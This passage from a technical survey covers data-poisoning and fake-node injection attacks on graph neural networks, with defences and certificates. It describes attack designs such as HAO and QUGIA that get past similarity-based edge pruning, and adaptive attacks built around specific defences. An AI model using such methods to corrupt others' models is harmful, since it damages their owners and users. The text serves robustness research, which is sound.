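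These gaps are as large as the damage from some attacks, so an accuracy after poisoning means little without the clean accuracy from the same experiment. Even the clean accuracy can be ambiguous, as in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, where two tables give the GCN's clean accuracy on PubMed as 74.4% and 80.0%. The lowest accuracy after the attack there, 58.7%, is therefore a fall of either 16 or 21 points.

### Accuracy drop, misclassification rate and targeted success

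Suppose a test set has 1,000 papers. A GCN trained on the clean graph classifies 820 of them correctly, and one trained on the poisoned graph classifies 740 correctly. The attack lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points. The misclassification rate is 26% after the attack, but it was 18% before.

The net loss of 80 papers can result from larger changes that partly cancel out. For example, the poisoned model might misclassify 100 of the 820 papers that the clean model got right, but correctly classify 20 of the 180 that the clean model got wrong. Some researchers count only nodes that the clean model classified correctly, which would give a success rate of 100/820, or 12.2%.

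A targeted attack needs another measure, the targeted success rate, which is the share of targeted papers that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. Suppose the attacker wants the model to put 100 of these papers in one wrong class. After poisoning, the model puts 30 of them in that class and 10 in other wrong classes. The targeted success rate is 30%, and the misclassification rate among the targets is 40%. If the clean model already put four of the 100 papers in the chosen class, the attack raised the targeted success rate by 26 percentage points.

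The term "attack success rate" can mean any of these. In *Camouflaged Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2022) use it for the misclassification rate when they attack the whole graph. Their attack, GAFNC, trains one neural network to generate fake nodes and another to distinguish them from real ones, which makes the fakes harder to spot. With 20 fake nodes on Cora, GAFNC reached a success rate of 48.8%. The victim's error rate on clean data was 15.0%, so the attack added 33.8 percentage points.

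Their text also gives an average success rate of about 71% for attacks on the whole graph, although the four rates in their results table average 52%. The higher figure nearly matches the result of dividing the rise in the error rate by the final error rate, which on Cora gives 33.8/48.8, or 69%. This is the share of the final errors that the attack added, which is much larger than the share of nodes it affected.

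### Retraining the victim

To measure poisoning, researchers have to train the victim after the attacker has finished:

1. Fix the data split, and give the attacker only the information that the threat model allows.
2. Generate the fake nodes, round their edges and features, and check them against the budget.
3. Train new victim models from random starting weights on the poisoned graph, using the validation nodes to choose settings.
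4. Measure accuracy on the real test nodes only.
5. Repeat with other random seeds and data splits, and rerun the attack if it involves chance.

The victim model should suit the graph. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) uses two layers of 16 hidden units and 200 training epochs for Cora-ML, but three layers of 256 units and 500 epochs for ogbn-arxiv. It repeats every experiment five times, which can still leave a lot of uncertainty on a small graph. With 1,000 test papers and 80% accuracy, the choice of test papers alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

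The protocol needs one more measurement for the unlearning attack by Zhang and colleagues, after the owner deletes the fake nodes, because measuring only after training would miss nearly all the damage.

The results also need baselines. One is the same model trained on the clean graph. Another is the model trained on a graph with the same number of fake nodes and edges as in the attack, but placed at random, which separates the effect of the attacker's choices from the effect of adding arbitrary nodes and edges.

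The random baseline can also show that a budget is looser than it looks. In the PubMed experiments by Jiang and colleagues, 20 fake nodes with random features and links raised the error rate from 12.2% to 41.8%. When Sun and colleagues added nearly 2,000 random nodes to PubMed, accuracy fell by only 8.5 points. Twenty nodes could hardly do three times as much damage under similar limits. GAFNC discourages dense links with a penalty instead of a fixed cap, so its fake nodes may have had far more links, or more extreme features. The full attack raised the error rate to 51.6%, so optimisation added about 10 points to the effect of random nodes.

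The third baseline is a model that ignores the edges. If the poisoned GNN does worse than this model, the owner would be better off without the graph. In the comparison from *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, an attack would have to lower the GCN's accuracy by about 24 points to bring it down to the level of the edge-free model. Language-model embeddings probably narrow this gap, because they give the edge-free model more informative features.

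This baseline also helps trace the cause of the damage. Fake nodes can affect a model that ignores edges only if they are labelled, because the model then trains on their false labels. The main results for NIPA, GANI, NICKI and GraphTextack do not include such a model.

### More fake nodes, more links, more labels

Sun and colleagues measured how the number of fake nodes affects the result of NIPA, their reinforcement-learning attack. They used 10% of Cora-ML's nodes for training and gave the fake nodes the same average number of links as the real ones. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN in percent. Its accuracy on the clean graph was 85.4%. The last row is calculated from the size of their training set.

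| Fake nodes, as a share of real ones | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random injection | 84.0 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| NIPA | 79.0 | 78.4 | 74.6 | 69.8 |
| Share of training labels that are fake | 9% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

The first 28 fake nodes lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and the next 112 lowered it by only 4.4. NIPA's lead over random injection stayed between 5 and 7.4 points. At the largest budget, random injection alone caused well over half of the damage.

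The last row shows why even random nodes are so harmful. NIPA's fake nodes and the random ones join the training set with labels, so adding 10% more nodes makes half of the victim's training labels fake. The fake nodes are present only during training in these experiments, so they do damage through the weights the victim learns.

Labelled fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph would supply 49% of the training labels in Cora's standard split, but only 8.5% in ogbn-arxiv's. Results for labelled fake nodes are therefore hard to carry over from one graph to the other.

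The effect of the label rate is less clear if the fake nodes are unlabelled. With more labelled papers, a fake node's links are more likely to reach one, but each labelled paper also counts for less in the training loss. Jiang and colleagues varied the share of nodes used for training from 20% to 80% and found that the extra data did little to restore accuracy under GAFNC. The loss that their attack is designed to raise does not include the fake nodes.

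The number of links per fake node also matters. Fake nodes that have the average number of links, all to real nodes, increase the number of links by twice the percentage by which they increase the number of nodes, because each existing link is shared by two real nodes. On Cora, 5% more nodes with four links each means 10% more links. When Sun and colleagues raised the average from three to ten links per fake node, accuracy fell sharply. They also deleted between 10% and 90% of the real links before attacking. NIPA was more effective on sparser graphs, because each real node had fewer real neighbours to outweigh a fake one.

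### GANI, with unlabelled fake nodes

Fang and colleagues also tested their attack, GANI, on Cora-ML, using 10% of the nodes for training. Their clean accuracy was almost the same as in the NIPA experiments. With 5% fake nodes, GANI lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, to 80.8%, while NIPA lowered it by 10.8 points.

One likely reason for the gap is that GANI's fake nodes have no labels. Another is that their features lack the continuous noise to which Tao and colleagues attribute NIPA's damage on Citeseer. Because the two experiments differ in both labels and features, they cannot show how much each contributes.

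GANI also ignores the effect of training when it chooses edges. For each fake node in turn, a genetic algorithm tries different sets of edges and counts how many test nodes a surrogate with fixed weights misclassifies. Many sets give the same count, so the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the set that lowers homophily most. The researchers retrain the victim model only when they measure the result.

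The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent with 5% fake nodes. By default, GANI uses the surrogate's predictions where it lacks true labels.

| | Cora, largest part | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 83.6 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GANI | 77.3 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| GANI with true labels | 74.9 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

Using true labels made GANI clearly stronger, although it had helped Metattack surprisingly little. GANI relies more heavily on labels. It uses them to choose the fake nodes' features, measure homophily and count errors, so a wrong prediction can weaken the attack in several ways.

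### NICKI, aimed at one class

NICKI, the attack in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning*, tries to make a classifier assign nodes of one target class to another class. Its effect looks much larger than that of NIPA or GANI, partly because both the budget and the accuracy are measured on the target class alone. On Cora, a GCN classified 81.9% of that class correctly without an attack. Adding fake nodes equal to 3% of the class lowered accuracy to 67.4%, and adding 10% lowered it to 43.5%. Random injection never lowered it below 79.1%.

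If the class has 400 papers, a ratio of 10% means 40 fake nodes, or 1.5% of the whole graph. The 38-point fall within the class would lower accuracy over all papers by less than six points if the other classes were unaffected. This is still a strong result for so few nodes, and accuracy within the class is the right measure for an attacker who cares only about those papers.

However, the strongest version of NICKI depends on all its fake nodes joining the training set with the label of the class the attacker wants the model to predict. With 10% of Cora's papers used for training, 40 fake nodes would supply about 13% of all training labels. The paper acknowledges that attackers don't control labelling, but assumes that whoever labels the nodes will be fooled by their resemblance to that class. Only the NICKI (hide) variant deliberately builds in this resemblance, and it lowered accuracy no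 further than 71.0% at the same ratio.

The authors' method of choosing poisoned graphs may also have made NICKI look stronger than it is. They ran the attack for 50 rounds and kept the graph that gave the lowest accuracy. If they measured that accuracy on the test nodes, some of the drop is due to chance. Among 50 equally effective poisoned graphs whose accuracies vary with a standard deviation of two points, the lowest would typically be about 4.5 points below the average. Training new victim models on the chosen graph with other seeds would remove this bias.

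### Why evasion figures cannot stand in for poisoning figures

An attack that works against fixed weights may fail once the victim retrains. A labelled paper with a fake neighbour still has its correct label, so training pushes the model to classify it correctly despite the neighbour. The model can then learn to give less weight to the features typical of fake nodes.

*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* tested this with two attacks designed for evasion, both with the penalty for dissimilar neighbours. After retraining on Cora, accuracy on the target class was 78.6% under AGIA at a ratio of 3% and 82.5% at 10%, compared with 81.9% on the clean graph. On Citeseer, TDGIA at 10% seems to have raised accuracy on the target class, from 74.0% on the clean graph to 81.1%. In Chen and colleagues' evasion tests, however, AGIA was the strongest attack on Cora.

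The paper also limited the fake nodes' features more tightly than the original attacks did, so retraining is not the only change. Fang and colleagues similarly found that TDGIA lowered a retrained GCN's accuracy on Cora by less than a percentage point. But they had replaced its optimised features with those of random real nodes, so they tested only its choice of edges.

Evasion figures can also underestimate the damage from poisoning. Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, would have looked almost harmless in an evasion test, because it did nearly all its damage through retraining. Evasion and poisoning figures therefore can't be converted into each other at a fixed rate.

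### GraphTextack's search over links and classes

*GRAPHTEXTACK* presents a poisoning attack on GNNs whose features come from a language model. The attack needs no gradients or surrogate model. The attacker queries a trained model to design the fake nodes, then adds them before the owner's next training run, so the attack suits models that are retrained regularly.

The attacker designs one fake node at a time, starting from 30 random candidates. Each candidate has a set of links, whose number comes from the degrees of real nodes, and a class that supplies its features. The attack does not write any text, although its name suggests that it does.

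After 50 generations of combining and mutating the best candidates, the attacker adds the top candidate to the graph and starts on the next fake node. Earlier fake nodes stay fixed, so the attacker searches over links and features together for each node, but not for all the fake nodes at once.

The attacker ranks candidates by

$$\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_2|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{N}_2}|C_v-C'_v|+\beta\cdot\mathrm{PR}.$$

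$\mathcal{N}_2$ is the set of nodes within two links of the fake node. $C_v$ and $C'_v$ are the model's highest class probabilities for node $v$ before and after the injection. PR is the fake node's PageRank, a measure of how central the node is in the graph. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms.

The first term is an odd measure of harm. If an attack changes a two-class prediction from 70% for the correct class to 70% for the wrong one, it has fully succeeded, but it adds nothing to the score because the highest probability is still 70%. If the probability of the correct class instead rises to 90%, the score rises. Like GANI's measure, this one comes from a model with fixed weights, so it leaves out the effect of retraining.

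With 50 generations of 30 candidates, GraphTextack needs up to 1,500 evaluations per fake node. Adding 5% more nodes would take about 200,000 evaluations on Cora and nearly 13 million on ogbn-arxiv. The paper reports that GraphTextack still had the lowest average running time of the attacks it compared, because it avoids gradients and surrogate models. The attacker also needs the model's predictions for a graph with a fake node that has not been added yet. This requirement is harder to meet than the computation, because a public service might not accept such queries.

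### GraphTextack on Cora and ogbn-arxiv

The main results are for One-for-All, a general-purpose graph model that encodes each node's text with a language model. The table gives its percentage accuracy after retraining, averaged over five runs. Preferential injection chooses links at random but favours papers that already have many links. The adapted version of Nettack, an early attack on single targets, copies features from real papers and optimises only the links.

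| Graph and attack | No attack | 1% fake nodes | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphTextack | 80.95 | 73.99 | 65.75 | 62.02 |
| Cora, Nettack | 80.95 | 76.83 | 68.47 | 62.59 |
| Cora, preferential | 80.95 | 77.34 | 73.49 | 72.39 |
| ogbn-arxiv, GraphTextack | 75.44 | 71.95 | 68.23 | 66.61 |
| ogbn-arxiv, Nettack | 75.44 | 73.96 | 69.93 | 66.76 |
| ogbn-arxiv, preferential | 75.44 | 74.86 | 72.53 | 69.27 |

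With 5% fake nodes, GraphTextack lowered accuracy by 18.9 points on Cora and 8.8 on ogbn-arxiv. Preferential injection accounts for almost half of the drop on Cora and about 70% on ogbn-arxiv.

The structure of the graphs may explain part of the difference. When fake nodes have typical degrees, Cora gets about one fake link for every five papers, and an affected paper has only about four real neighbours to offset it. On ogbn-arxiv, there are about seven fake links for every ten papers, but the average paper has 14 real neighbours, so each fake neighbour matters less even though more papers have one. The larger share of training labels in ogbn-arxiv may also protect the victim model.

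GraphTextack optimises links and features together, while Nettack, as used in this comparison, optimises only the links. With 1% fake nodes, GraphTextack leads by 2.8 points on Cora and 2.0 on ogbn-arxiv. With 5%, Nettack does practically as much damage, trailing by 0.6 and 0.15 points, and the second gap is well within the variation between runs. The two attacks also use different search methods, so the larger gaps at small budgets may not come from optimising links and features together.

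A GCN trained on language-model embeddings was more vulnerable. GraphTextack lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 55.6% on Cora and from 69.5% to 56.5% on ogbn-arxiv, again with 5% fake nodes. On Cora, WTGIA, which optimises words and then writes a matching text, lowered accuracy slightly further, to 55.1%. On ogbn-arxiv, Nettack lowered accuracy more than GraphTextack did with 1% fake nodes.

The paper also reports tests with parts of GraphTextack removed one at a time, using One-for-All as the victim. The table gives the accuracy in percent with 5% fake nodes.

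| Version | Cora | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 62.02 | 66.61 |
| Without combining parents | 63.35 | 67.85 |
| Without mutation | 63.25 | 69.75 |
| Without the change in confidence | 63.49 | 70.89 |
| Without PageRank | 64.01 | 67.04 |

On Cora, removing any one part weakens the attack by at most two points. On ogbn-arxiv, the attack loses nearly half its effect without the change in confidence. PageRank helps less consistently, and with 2% fake nodes the attack was slightly stronger without it on both graphs. No version fixes the class while evolving the links, or the reverse, so the experiments don't test whether searching over both is worthwhile.

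Other results in the paper show how much the setting matters. An adapted TDGIA with 5% fake nodes lowered One-for-All's accuracy on Cora by 14.7 points, whereas the version Fang and colleagues tested lowered a GCN's by 0.9. Both versions used features from real nodes, but the studies differ in the victim, its features and the data split. *GRAPHTEXTACK* also includes labels for the fake nodes in its definition of the poisoned graph, without making clear whether the victim trains on them. If it does, false labels could explain much of the difference, including the large effect of preferential injection.

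### Random fake nodes in a locally private network

*Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (Varun, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which fake nodes hardly reduced accuracy. In a locally private network, each user's device adds random noise to the user's features and label before sending them, so the server never receives the originals. The model then averages features over many neighbours to remove some of the noise, and corrects the labels in a similar way.

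Each fake node had random features, a random label and a single link to one of the real nodes with the most neighbours. For comparison, Varun and colleagues also changed the labels of real high-degree nodes to random wrong ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a locally private GCN with the strongest feature-averaging setting they tested.

| Share of nodes injected or relabelled | 10% | 30% | 50% |
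|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, fake nodes | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| Cora, wrong labels | 70.2 | 53.6 | 39.7 |
| PubMed, fake nodes | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| PubMed, wrong labels | 74.0 | 59.6 | 45.1 |

Accuracy did not fall even when the attackers added half as many fake nodes as real ones. Varun and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker cannot see the real data, so the fake nodes are random, and because the model already has to handle so much noise that a little more makes no difference.

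The choice of links probably weakened the attack further. The attackers linked to well-connected nodes, hoping they would spread the noise to their many neighbours, but such nodes are also the hardest to influence. In the GCN formula, a fake node with one link has a weight of 0.29 in the average for a paper with four real links, but only 0.07 for a paper with a hundred. NIPA and GraphTextack give each fake node several links, chosen for their effect.

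The averaging that removes the privacy noise is likely to dilute random fake features as well. The amount of averaging affected accuracy much more than the number of fake nodes did. With 10% fake nodes on Cora, accuracy was 55.6% at the lowest averaging setting and 78.4% at the highest, although Varun and colleagues conclude that this setting has no significant impact.

The experiments do not show that local privacy protects a GNN from optimised fake nodes, because they tested only unoptimised ones. They also did not test the same injection on an ordinary GCN, which might have resisted it just as well. In the NICKI experiments on Cora, where the GCN had no privacy noise, random fake nodes equal to 15% of the target class lowered its accuracy by only two points.

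## Defences, and victims that differ from the surrogate

Most of the victims in these tests averaged over every edge in the poisoned graph. An owner who expects fake nodes can delete suspicious edges first, and an attacker who cares only about damage makes those edges easy to find. For example, in the toy graph, the real papers P, Q and R have identical features, while the fake paper F shares no words with them.

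### Pruning dissimilar neighbours

The feature step tends to create this contrast because a paper often lacks the words that push it towards another class. Chen and colleagues plotted the homophily of every node, $h_u=\mathrm{sim}(r_u,X_u)$, which compares a node's features with the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Edge modification changed the distribution only slightly, but injection created a noticeable group of nodes outside the original range.

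A homophily-based defence ignores neighbours that are too dissimilar. In each layer $k$, it computes a node's new representation as

$$H_u^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W_k\cdot\rho\big(\big\{\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{sim}(X_u,X_v)>\tau]\;H_v^{(k-1)}:\ v\in\mathcal{N}(u)\cup\{u\}\big\}\big)\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the usual averaging, $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity the owner will accept. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ removes a neighbour's contribution if its similarity is $\tau$ or less.

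The best-known version is GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik introduced in 2020. It filters edges by cosine similarity in every layer and smooths the result across layers. The published code needs time or memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes. The ogbn-arxiv graph has 28.7 billion node pairs, of which only 1.17 million have an edge. Chen and colleagues therefore built two more efficient versions, EGuard and RGAT.

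The threshold $\tau$ is hard to choose. Binary word features never have a negative similarity, so a threshold of zero removes only neighbours with no word in common, and a fake paper can pass by including one of its target's words. A higher threshold also deletes real citations. *PEANUT* tested a filter on Cora that used Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. A linearised GNN classified 86.9% of nodes correctly without the filter, 86.1% with a threshold of 0.01 and 83.5% with a threshold of 0.05.

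Pruning also can't undo all the damage from an attack like NIPA, whose labelled fake nodes stay in the training set even after they lose their edges.

### A theorem about pruned graphs

Chen and colleagues prove that pruning can make injection weaker than edge modification, the reverse of their result for undefended models. Their proof covers an attacker who starts with added edges between real nodes, replaces each edge with a fake node connected to both ends, and optimises the fake nodes' features by PGD. It assumes that the victim and the surrogate are both linearised and that the attacker trains the surrogate on at least one node from each class.

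The defender removes every edge whose similarity is no higher than $s_G$, the lowest similarity between any two linked nodes in the original graph. The injection attack then does no more damage than the modification attack it came from.

The proof also assumes that no node is isolated and that each node has one feature per class, equal to 1 for its own class and $-1/(C-1)$ for every other class, where $C$ is the number of classes. These features determine the label, so a classifier would not need the graph. Two nodes of the same class have a similarity of 1, and two nodes of different classes have a similarity of $-1/(C-1)$, or −0.17 with seven classes. If the original graph has any edge between classes, $s_G$ is −0.17 and the defender deletes all such edges, including the real ones and any that a modification attacker added. Real features vary much more, so the theorem is better as an explanation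 of why pruning works than as a guarantee for Cora.

Poisoning also makes the threshold hard to set, because the owner needs the lowest similarity in the clean graph but may only have the poisoned one. If the owner used the poisoned graph's minimum, the fake edges would determine the threshold and most of them would remain. A fixed threshold avoids this but lowers accuracy, as described above.

### A penalty on lost homophily

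Attackers can respond by making the fake nodes more like their neighbours. The Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO), also by Chen and colleagues, subtracts the fake nodes' average homophily from the attack loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HAO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{f}h_f.$$

The sum runs over the $m$ fake nodes, and $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker will give up for similarity. They chose a penalty over a strict limit because cutting every edge that broke the limit would have removed all the injected edges.

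The toy graph shows why a similarity filter weakens an attack. If F has features $(x,y)$ and one link to P, it moves P to class 2 when $y$ is greater than $x+3.33$. Without a filter, $(0, 3.4)$ is enough. If the owner requires a cosine similarity above 0.5, F needs features of about $(4.6, 7.9)$, so its second feature has to more than double. If the required similarity is above 0.71, $x$ must be larger than $y$, so no values work, however large.

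The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best homophily-based defence in the evasion tests by Chen and colleagues. The figure after each arrow is for the attack with HAO. The best defence may differ between entries, so an owner would match these figures only by happening to choose the best one each time.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.74 | 74.85 | 93.17 |
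| PGD, random edges | 83.08 → 52.60 | 74.70 → 69.05 | 84.91 → 79.33 |
| AGIA | 83.44 → 47.24 | 74.72 → 70.24 | 85.21 → 75.14 |
| TDGIA | 83.44 → 56.95 | 74.76 → 60.91 | 88.32 → 74.77 |
| ATDGIA | 83.07 → 42.18 | 74.72 → 61.08 | 86.03 → 80.86 |
| Model without edges | 61.75 | 65.55 | 84.14 |

Without HAO, pruning stops nearly all the damage on Cora and Citeseer, almost regardless of how the attacker chose the edges and features. With HAO, every attack makes the best of these defences on Cora perform worse than the model that ignores edges. A one-pass attack is the strongest here on each of the three graphs, although on Computers it leads the alternating attack, AGIA, by less than half a point.

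HAO did much less damage to models that also used layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to small harmful perturbations as it learns. The best such model had 75.25% accuracy on Cora under AGIA with HAO, compared with 87.29% on the clean graph. When attacks targeted the whole test set, the best of these models remained more accurate than the edge-free model on every graph tested. Attacks on 800 chosen nodes were more successful, and the strongest made even the best model less accurate than the edge-free one on three of the four graphs.

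HAO weakens an attack if the victim has no defence. Liu and colleagues ran the same attacks against three undefended GNNs and three homophily-based defences. Their accuracy scores apparently measure how many predictions stay the same, rather than how many are correct, because some reach 1.000 under attack on Citeseer. With 5% fake nodes on Cora, adding HAO to TDGIA lowered the share of predictions it changed on undefended models from 10.1% to 7.1%, and raised it on defended models from 1.6% to 9.1%. Adding HAO to AGIA lowered the share on undefended models only from 8.0% to 7.7%, and raised it on defended models from 1.9% to 9.0%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim prunes edges therefore has good reason to include HAO.

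These are all evasion results. In the class-specific poisoning tests, AGIA with this penalty did almost no damage after the victim retrained. Whether HAO helps an attack that optimises through the victim's training is still unknown.

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) object in *JANUS* that homophily is only a stand-in for looking real. Their evasion attack instead penalises the optimal-transport distance between a fake node's features and those of well-connected real nodes near the target. Optimal transport measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. For a single fake node, the standard definition reduces to the average squared distance to the real nodes, which is smallest at their mean. HAO also compares each fake node with an average of its neighbours, so the two penalties may be more alike than the objection suggests. The attack also trains a neural network to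 distinguish modified graphs from real ones and learns to fool it. This could remove oddities in the links that neither penalty covers.

### Attacks designed for a particular defence

HAO is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that hardly anyone who proposed a defence had tested it this way. They sorted 49 published defences into categories, picked seven popular ones before running any experiments, and designed attacks for each.

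Measured robustness was 40% lower on average under their attacks than under attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. For attacks on the whole test set, they plotted the victim's accuracy against the attacker's budget and measured robustness as the area between that curve and the accuracy of a model that uses no edges. They counted the area only up to the budget at which the owner would do better without the graph. Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, even though the researchers had tuned the defences' settings for robustness.

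SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank version to filter out unusual edges, had the worst result. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora-ML lowered the model's accuracy below 24%. An initial attack on SVD-GCN took three days to develop, while one on Jaccard-GCN, which prunes edges by the similarity measure described above, took half an hour.

Many defenders looked at the edges one attack produced, found a property that set them apart, and built a filter for it. An attacker can get past such a filter by restricting the search to edges that pass it. Some defences also contain steps that block gradients, such as a hard similarity threshold. The attacker can replace or switch off these steps while designing the attack, then test the result against the complete defence. In poisoning with Metattack or Meta-PGD, the attacker has to differentiate through the defence's whole training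 procedure, so steps that block gradients anywhere in that procedure have to be handled in the same way.

These attacks add and delete edges between real nodes, so the 40% figure does not apply directly to fake nodes. Deleting edges was especially useful against the defences GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, but an injection attacker can't delete edges. GNNGuard may therefore be more robust to injection than to these attacks, though the HAO results show that it is far from safe.

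### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. It holds whether the attacker alternates between edges and features, optimises them jointly or uses a method not yet invented. A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because a better attack may exist.

Training many classifiers on separate parts of the data and letting them vote can give a certificate against poisoning. If a fake node can enter only one part, it can change only one vote. Suppose 22 of 30 classifiers vote for one class and 6 vote for the runner-up. Seven changed votes would, at worst, leave the first class ahead by 15 to 13, so the prediction is certified against seven fake nodes.

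*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) develops this approach as PGNNCert, which has two versions. PGNNCert-N divides the graph by nodes, and its guarantee holds however many edges each fake node has. PGNNCert-E divides the graph by edges, so a fake node with five edges could change five votes, and the seven votes in the example above would cover only one such node.

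In the tests, each fake node had five edges, and the number of fake nodes varied. PGNNCert-N certified more nodes than any earlier method in the comparison. PGNNCert-E beat most of them, but not the better version of Bi-RS, a certificate based on randomised smoothing.

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the graph, each with random deletions, and takes the most common answer. If each copy omits 80% of the nodes, a given fake node appears in about one copy in five. But real neighbours are omitted just as often, and defending against poisoning requires training a separate model on each copy.

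Voting similarly reduces clean accuracy. If an owner divided Cora's 140 training labels among 30 classifiers, each would have fewer than five labelled papers for seven classes. Dividing the labels into more parts allows a larger certified budget but weakens each classifier. A more recent certificate, in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), combines partitioning with self-training, in which a model adds some of its own predictions to its training labels. This could ease the shortage of labels, though a classifier that starts with very few may also train on its own wrong predictions.

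Certificates for single nodes can be too pessimistic because they assume the attacker can use the whole budget on each node separately. Suppose an attacker can add 20 edges, needs four to change any one prediction, and cannot use an edge against more than one target. Then none of 50 test nodes is certified individually, but the attacker can change at most five predictions at once. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) introduced the first certificate for injection that bounds the number of predictions any single poisoned or altered graph could change.

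Finding the exact bound is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case efficiently), so the method relaxes the problem to a linear program. The relaxation gives the modelled attacker more freedom than a real one has, so the bound remains valid but may count too many nodes as vulnerable. In the experiments, the collective certificate still covered a larger share of nodes, and larger budgets, than existing methods. It guarantees only how many predictions survive, so it is less useful to an owner worried about a particular account.

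Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, managed to solve a poisoning problem exactly, for an attacker who changes training labels. Their method relies on the fact that a very wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier with a convex training problem. With two classes, labelled −1 and 1, the certificate for a node $t$ comes from

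$$\min_{\tilde y,\,\alpha}\ \mathrm{sign}(\hat p_t)\sum_i \tilde y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}\qquad\text{where }\alpha\text{ solves the SVM's training problem for the labels }\tilde y.$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the prediction score with the original labels, $\tilde y$ are the altered labels, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of labelled node $i$ in the trained SVM. The kernel $Q_{ti}$ measures how strongly training on node $i$ affects the prediction for node $t$. If the minimum is positive, no permitted change of labels can flip the prediction.

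This is the same kind of bilevel problem that a poisoning attacker faces. Because the inner problem is convex, Sabanayagam and colleagues can replace it with its optimality conditions. They then rewrite products of variables as linear inequalities, which leaves a single mixed-integer linear program. The program needs a variable for every pair of labelled nodes, or 19,600 for Cora's standard split and about 8.3 billion for ogbn-arxiv. The guarantee is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for sufficiently wide finite ones.

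Extending the method to fake nodes would be much harder. Changing labels leaves the kernel fixed, so the owner can compute it once, but every injected edge or feature changes the kernel. The method therefore offers no protection against node injection, though it is useful for judging how much damage changed labels alone can do. On the Karate Club, a small social network, one changed label lowered a GCN's accuracy by 50%. On larger graphs, most models' worst-case accuracy stopped falling over a middle range of budgets, so changing more labels there did little extra damage.

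### When the surrogate is the wrong model

An attacker who trains a surrogate has to assume that the victim has the same weaknesses. In their attack on unlearning, Zhang and colleagues allow the victim to have a different architecture, training procedure and unlearning method, but explicitly assume that it learns in a similar way to the surrogate.

In the Karate Club experiments, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that a linearised GCN was much more robust to a changed label than the GCN itself. The ranking of architectures also varied greatly from one graph to another, so an attacker can't rely on a fixed list of vulnerable models.

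Mujkanovic and colleagues measured transfer more directly by testing each of their adaptive attacks on the other models. In 15 out of 16 cases, the most damaging attack on a model was the one designed for it. But many models were also vulnerable to at least one attack designed for another model, and attacks designed for ProGNN, a defence that adjusts the graph as it trains, transferred particularly well. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest testing new defences on their collection of altered graphs first. Failing this test shows that a defence is not robust, but a defence that passes still needs testing against an attack designed for it, since SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test.

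An attack can also fail if the victim is trained with a different random seed from the surrogate. When an evasion attack was designed against ProGNN and the model was then retrained on the altered graph, the changes worked only if the retraining used the same seed. Training several surrogates with different seeds, and choosing one at random for each gradient step, solved the problem. Any poisoning attacker can easily take this precaution, and it is useful because the attacker has no way to know the victim's seed.

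Differences in training can protect the victim even when the attack accounts for pruning. In the Cora tests of AGIA with HAO, where the surrogate was a three-layer GCN, the best robust model without layer normalisation and adversarial training kept 61.59% accuracy, while the best with both kept 75.25%. Both groups contain several models, so the gap does not isolate the effect of either measure. A difference in how the owner prepares the data can matter even more. For example, WTGIA's texts did much less harm on Cora when the victim used language-model embeddings instead of the word features the attacker expected.

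### QUGIA: learning from the victim's answers

An attacker can avoid these mismatches by querying the victim. QUGIA, by Liu and colleagues, tries sets of changes to its copy of a target's features and keeps each set only if the attack improves, judging by the victim's scores. It also keeps a running estimate of how useful each feature entry is. It explores new entries in early trials and mostly reuses those already chosen in later ones.

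Copying the target's features also protects the fake node from pruning. If a target paper has 18 words and QUGIA adds ten others to the copy, the cosine similarity between the two nodes is still 0.80. The limit on changed entries keeps the fake node similar to its target, so no separate penalty needs tuning.

The table gives the share of predictions that remained after an attack added 5% fake nodes, for QUGIA and for the strongest of the other attacks. Each figure is an average over three models.

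| Graph | Undefended: QUGIA | Undefended: best other | Defended: QUGIA | Defended: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.815 | 0.898 | 0.818 | 0.908 |
| Pubmed | 0.820 | 0.924 | 0.833 | 0.925 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.778 | 0.881 | 0.765 | 0.856 |

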